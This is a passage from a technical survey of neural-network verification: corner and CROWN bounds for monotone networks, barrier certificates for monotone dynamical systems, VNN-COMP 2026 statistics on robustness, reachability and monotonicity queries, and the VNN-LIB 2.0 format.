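| Layers | Two corners | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN | Time, CROWN | Time, α-CROWN |
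|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 24× | 1,490× |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 54× | 6,130× |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 112× | 8,750× |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 256× | 20,600× |

With eight layers, the corner passes took 0.2 milliseconds and α-CROWN took 4.3 seconds. For shallow networks, the corner bounds are much looser than CROWN's, but the width penalty can correct this. With three layers and β = 0.05, the penalty reduced the ratio on this function from 1.82 to 1.004 without lowering accuracy. At β = 1 the enclosure was still tight, but the network was flatter than the data, and R² (the share of the variation that the network explains) fell from 0.985 to 0.939.

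In the reported tests without the penalty, the constrained network's R² was at most 0.011 below the unconstrained network's. With four layers, however, the constrained network left about 1% of the variation unexplained, roughly fifty times as much as the unconstrained network, which left about 0.02%.

For this design, ordinary interval bounds give the same enclosure as evaluating the two corners, because layers with non-negative weights map the lower limits of their inputs to the lower limits of their outputs, and likewise for the upper limits. Interval propagation was about ten times slower in the experiments, but Fingerhut and colleagues do not separate this slowdown from software overhead. The main benefit therefore comes from training a network for which the simplest bounds are tight.

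The benchmarks are small regression tasks for networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer in each part, and none comes from the verification competition. CROWN and α-CROWN bounded only the constrained networks, so the results do not show how they would perform on an ordinary network of equal accuracy. In a test with 100 inputs, the zonotope enclosures of ordinary networks were too wide by a factor of 360, compared with 1.17 for the corner enclosures of constrained networks. But some of those ordinary networks had an R² below 0.9, and the paper's rules exclude such cases from comparisons. With 20 inputs, where both kinds of network fitted well, the factors were 1.77 for zonotopes and 1.07 for corners.

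The design also did well when the network predicted the state of two connected water tanks over many steps. Its enclosure stayed close to the sampled states, while the median zonotope enclosure of ordinary eight-layer networks was more than a million wide after eleven steps. However, the tank system is itself monotone when the inflow is constant, which is the best case for the method.

### Safety of monotone dynamical systems

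A system x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t)) is monotone if a larger state and a larger input never lead to a smaller next state. Traffic often behaves this way, since more cars on a road now do not mean fewer cars later. If the initial state of such a system lies in a box, the trajectory from the highest corner with the largest inputs never falls below any other.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses monotonicity to prove safety with no time limit. It assumes that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, as with congestion. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B that is low on initial states, high on unsafe states, and cannot rise above a threshold δ once below it. The paper proves that a monotone system of this kind is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, so in principle, searching only among monotone networks does not exclude any safe system.

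Monotonicity also reduces the check to the corners of finitely many cells. If a cell's lowest corner satisfies B(low) ≤ δ, then B must also be at most δ after one step from its highest corner. The same bound then holds after one step from every other state in the cell, because each of those next states lies below the highest corner's next state.

The closed loop from an earlier section, which halves the state at every step, needs only three cells. Let the states run from 0 to 3, the initial set be [1, 2] and the states from 2.5 upwards be unsafe. With B(x) = x and δ = 2, the cells are [0, 2], [2, 2.5] and [2.5, 3]. One step from the upper corners of the first two cells leads to 1 and 1.25, both below 2. B exceeds 2 throughout the third cell, so that cell needs no check.

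For larger systems, the paper represents B by a Max-Monotone Network. Each branch takes the maximum of the inputs, or of non-negatively weighted sums of them, and passes it through a small monotone network. The output is the minimum over the branches. Training penalises violations at the corners, and a loss of exactly zero completes the proof. If training stalls, the program refines the cells or checks the state after K steps instead of one. On a two-segment road, four cells were enough with K = 100, while K = 1 required 103,000 cells.

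| System | States | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |

Two earlier methods ran out of memory or did not finish within 12 hours on these systems, but neither uses monotonicity. Networks with non-negative weights and classical min-max networks also failed to certify the traffic and population models within 12 hours.

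These problems are easier than they look from the number of states. In a monotone system, a single state c can prove safety if it lies above all initial states, is outside the unsafe set, and does not rise in any coordinate after one step with the largest input. No trajectory from an initial state can then exceed c in any coordinate. In the traffic model, initial densities are at most 5, densities above 40 are unsafe, and a density of 10 in every segment meets the condition, so one simulator call would have been enough to prove safety.

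The oscillator problem requires a controller as well as a proof, but it also has a simple solution. If all phases are equal and the controller does nothing, the state stays constant, so the highest initial state can serve as c. A learned certificate is more useful when no single state works or nobody knows how to find one.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The user must know from physics or from the system's structure that it is monotone, since the method does not check this.
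- The simulator must accept any state and return the correct next one.
- The number of samples grows only linearly with the number of states if the number of cells does not grow with it.
- Training may never reach zero loss.
- A learned controller must itself be monotone, so it may never answer a higher state with a lower input. This excludes the controller u = −x/2 from the halving example, although the closed loop it produces is monotone.

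According to the paper, any system can become part of a larger monotone one, which relaxes the first assumption. The larger system tracks a lower and an upper state and updates them with a mixed-monotone decomposition, so the result again depends on which decomposition is used. For the halving example, d(x, x') = x − x'/2 turns [1, 2] into [0, 1.5], the same growing enclosure as when a verifier treats state and control as independent. The decomposition d(x, x') = x/2 gives the exact set, [0.5, 1].

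Alavi and colleagues instead divide a system that is not monotone into monotone subsystems. This is always possible if each derivative of g never changes sign, because a subsystem can receive the negative of any state that lowers its output. Each subsystem gets its own certificate from corner samples. Together, the certificates prove the whole system safe if a matrix inequality over the connections also holds.

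## Why robustness received more attention

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, and monotonicity has received much less attention than reachability. Reachability was among the first properties that researchers verified, and it has a large literature in control engineering. There are few papers on verifying monotonicity and even fewer tools for it. The two properties may therefore have received less attention than robustness for different reasons.

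### What the 2026 competition tested

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives a rough measure of how much attention each property gets, because its benchmarks come from researchers and companies, and the participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmark families with 3,618 queries. Ladner and colleagues describe the property checked in 23 of the families. The table sorts these 23 by property and shows how many of their queries the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled.

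| Property | Families | Queries | Sum of time limits | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 60 h | 2,021 |
| Output limits or control | 7 | 460 | 45 h | 458 |
| Monotonicity mixed with other properties | 2 | 256 | 12 h | 256 |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 3 | 280 | 11 h | 279 |
| No description | 7 | 395 | 20 h | 395 |

Robustness accounts for 62% of the queries, but almost half of these come from one family of 1,080 short queries about sentences. Measured by time limit, its share is 41%, followed by output limits and control at 30%. The distinction between these two categories is not sharp. One family of queries tests whether a network that draws a car at a requested distance draws it at about that distance. Its proposers call this robustness, but the table lists it under output limits and control because the query sets a limit on an output.

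The benchmark families on aircraft bearings and on networks for databases and video streaming include monotonicity alongside other properties. Judging by its name, only one family is devoted to monotonicity. It has 50 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one, so no query required a proof that monotonicity holds.

### Reachability came first

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification began with networks that control autonomous systems and only later spread to robustness. They call ACAS Xu the field's oldest benchmark.

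Reachability analysis is older than neural network verification. Software engineers have long used it to show, for instance, that a set of concurrent programs never deadlocks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) cites one survey on propagating sets of states, another on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability (which obtains such sets from a differential equation), and others on related safety methods. Much of this work appears in control engineering, and tools for closed-loop systems have their own annual comparison, so anyone who looks only at VNN-COMP will underestimate how much attention reachability has received.

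Monotonicity has no comparable history in verification. In 2020, Liu and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored how to prove a property of a ReLU network's gradients over the whole input domain. In 2023, Boetius and Leue found that verification still dealt almost exclusively with small regions around known inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues list whole-domain robustness and the equivalence of two networks as classic examples of properties that must hold for any input, but they don't list monotonicity.

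### A failure that anyone can see

In 2013 researchers showed that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify it. Refaeli and colleagues credit this work on adversarial examples with drawing the verification community's attention to robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians.

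Violations of monotonicity can be just as common, as Sivaraman and colleagues found, but they are harder to notice. The label "ostrich" on a photograph of a dog is obviously wrong, while a credit score of 0.4 looks normal until someone compares it with the score of a poorer applicant. Even plotting the score against each feature may not reveal a violation, as Liu and colleagues found with the criminal records in COMPAS.

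Robustness also gives researchers a number to improve. The certified accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One of the 2026 benchmarks includes a network with 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. Its proposer ran 60,000 robustness checks on six such networks, and 2,994 of them reached the 1,000-second limit. Some of those images may well be robust, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy without changing the network. A whole-domain monotonicity proof gives only one yes or no per network and feature, which is a poor basis for rankings.

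### Specifications from labelled data

A robustness specification needs an input, its correct label and a radius. Any labelled dataset supplies the first two, so a script can generate thousands of specifications without any information about what the network is for. One image benchmark started with 100 randomly drawn test images for each of two networks and left out those that were too easy to verify. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, the engineers who designed the system had to say which advisories would be dangerous in which situations. A benchmark on power grids needed four kinds of physical constraint, such as limits on the power flowing through a line.

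Even an expert who knows the requirement may struggle to write it down. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities people reason about, such as speeds and switch positions, and the vectors of numbers that a network takes as input. A yes-or-no input becomes 0 or 1. Listing many allowed values separately makes verification much slower, so users often allow everything from 0 to 1, including values that mean nothing. Including these values can change the verification result, as it does for the example network's monotonicity in x1. Robustness on images mostly avoids this problem because a pixel is already a number.

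This reason is strong for unsafe-output properties, where someone has to define the unsafe region, but weaker for monotonicity. The script for the aircraft bearings generates monotonicity queries around random test points as easily as robustness queries. Someone has to decide only once which inputs should raise or lower the output, and lenders usually know this already. The property "more income never lowers the score" covers every applicant and doesn't need a radius.

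By contrast, the radius in a robustness query is often arbitrary. In three of the image benchmarks, the proposers removed the queries that a simple bounding method could already prove. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but it selects queries by difficulty rather than by whether a user needs the answer.

### Inputs without a natural order

Monotonicity would be a pointless requirement for pixels or the numbers that represent a word. Making one pixel brighter, for example, should not consistently raise or lower the score for "cat". In the competition, ten of the 11 robustness families concern images and the other concerns sentences. In the seven families on output limits and control, the networks have between 2 and 402 inputs, which are mostly physical quantities such as distances, angles and electrical loads. The two families that include monotonicity use sensor readings and data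 from computer systems. The choice of property seems to depend on the type of input, and much of deep learning deals with images and text.

The whole domain is also hard to define for images. Most arrays of pixels look like noise, and there is no reason to require anything of a network on inputs it will never receive. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the realistic inputs, so the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training data, which is essentially what robustness checks use. For a credit model, by contrast, a box with limits on age, income and debt is at least a reasonable approximation of the domain.

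An image can still depend on a quantity that has an order, such as the strength of the fire in the wildfire study. The network that draws cars could also be checked for monotonicity, since the predicted distance should grow with the requested distance, but its benchmark tests only whether the prediction stays within a range.

### How hard the proofs are

Worst-case complexity cannot explain why monotonicity received less attention than robustness, because deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete, just like proving output limits or robustness. Liu and colleagues give a more practical explanation, that monotonicity is the greater challenge because it concerns the whole domain and not just the neighbourhood of one input.

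The competition results partly support them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 robustness queries on an image network with 138 million parameters. The two families that clearly cover a whole domain have at most six inputs, but one of them includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, so the number of inputs appears to matter more than network size.

But robustness proofs aren't easy either. Of the 208 queries that α,β-CROWN left open in the first three rows of the table, 206 concern robustness. In the benchmark built from networks with high certified accuracy, it settled only 38 of 60 queries, and no tool proved any property of the networks that recognise traffic signs. Robustness isn't necessarily the harder property, since the proposers of several of these benchmarks deliberately chose difficult queries, but these results show that difficulty alone doesn't deter researchers.

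Difficulty more plausibly favored robustness because researchers can adjust how hard a robustness query is. If a tool fails at a radius of 0.1, they can report results at 0.01 and enlarge the radius as their methods improve. A whole-domain property has no such intermediate steps unless researchers accept a weaker claim. The wildfire study did this by comparing scores only with a fixed baseline, and α,β-CROWN settled every monotonicity query within minutes. Standard tools could therefore handle some useful monotonicity checks, but we do not know whether they could do so for a credit model with 30 features.

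### Shared tools, and a format for one run

Robustness is a special case of reachability, so work on one usually benefits the other, and the attention to robustness helped reachability more than it hurt it. NNV and CORA can analyse closed loops and also compete on image classifiers. α,β-CROWN, whose developers tested it mainly on robustness, settled 458 of the 460 queries on output limits and control.

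Monotonicity benefited less, because the usual bounds are too loose for comparing two copies of a network. Still, in the family on databases and video streaming, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries, some of which require monotonicity. Seven tools resolved every query in the bearings family.

The file format was another obstacle. The competition adopted VNN-LIB in its second year, and in version 1.0 users could compare two runs of a network only by merging two copies of it into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file was not the one the user would deploy. Users also had to state the negation of the property they wanted to prove, and a robustness specification that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

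However, the format was inconvenient for other properties too. A benchmark on aircraft taxiing had to pass the network's inputs through to its outputs, because the limit on the output depended on the input. The power-grid benchmark built the sines and cosines of its constraints into the network itself. Researchers interested in monotonicity could have worked around the format as well, as the database benchmark did. The format probably reflected what researchers already wanted to verify and then slightly discouraged work on other properties.

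### Monotonicity can be built in

The people who most needed monotonicity could get it without a verifier. Architectures that are monotone for any weights date from the 1990s, about two decades before the first attempts to verify monotonicity. Liu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that it relied either on special architectures or on training penalties that did not guarantee monotonicity. Statisticians had also been building monotone models for decades.

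Robust training does not remove the need for verification in the same way. It makes proofs easier and more likely to succeed, but someone still has to run the verifier on each image to check whether the network is robust there. Designers can enforce a limit on a single output by cutting off larger values, but this does not enforce a rule such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is straight ahead", which links particular outputs to particular situations.

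This removes much of the demand for monotonicity verifiers, which is probably the main reason there are so few. Some networks, like those for bearings and wildfires, still need a verifier, which is why industrial projects like these produced some of the few monotonicity checks on networks meant for real use.

### What had changed by 2026

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB removes the restriction to one run. For the example network, a query about monotonicity in x1 could look like this, after a first line that states the version:

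```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line specifies that f and g are the same file. The assertions describe a counterexample, in which x1 rises, x2 stays the same and the output falls. A verifier could return the pair from the first section, X = (0.5, 0) and U = (1, 0). As in version 1.0, the user has to negate the property.

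A query can also declare two networks "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure but different weights. This is useful for checking that a network still behaves similarly after retraining or conversion to lower precision. Other additions let a specification refer to several inputs and outputs, or to values inside the network.

Every family in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new format. Four other families were available only in that format, including the monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu and a family of isomorphic ACAS Xu networks. All four were in the secondary track because fewer than half of the teams voted for them. Two to five of the 13 tools scored points on each. On the isomorphic networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, 46 of them with a proof, so at least one tool can already prove properties of two networks at once. PyRAT settled 40, and its developers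 extended it in 2026 to track relations between several networks. The organisers want to use only the new format from 2027.

Companies and engineers have also added benchmarks in which the inputs have a physical meaning, but the older ones are no longer difficult for the best tools. Nine tools settled every query about aircraft taxiing, and the bearings benchmark is also solved. Progress on reachability and monotonicity will be hard to measure until someone proposes larger benchmarks.

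Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages that researchers have developed to let experts state requirements more directly. CAISAR can express properties of several networks, link them to datasets and pass the resulting queries to many different verifiers. Vehicle lets users write "for all" directly and define how physical quantities map to network inputs, which addresses the embedding gap. It can also turn a specification into a training objective, so the developer can train and verify the network against the same specification. However, Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

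An engineer using either language must still work out which outputs are unsafe or which inputs should raise a score, and this takes time and knowledge of the application. The wildfire team had formulated its requirements in general terms by 2022, and in 2026 it reported queries that a standard verifier could process.
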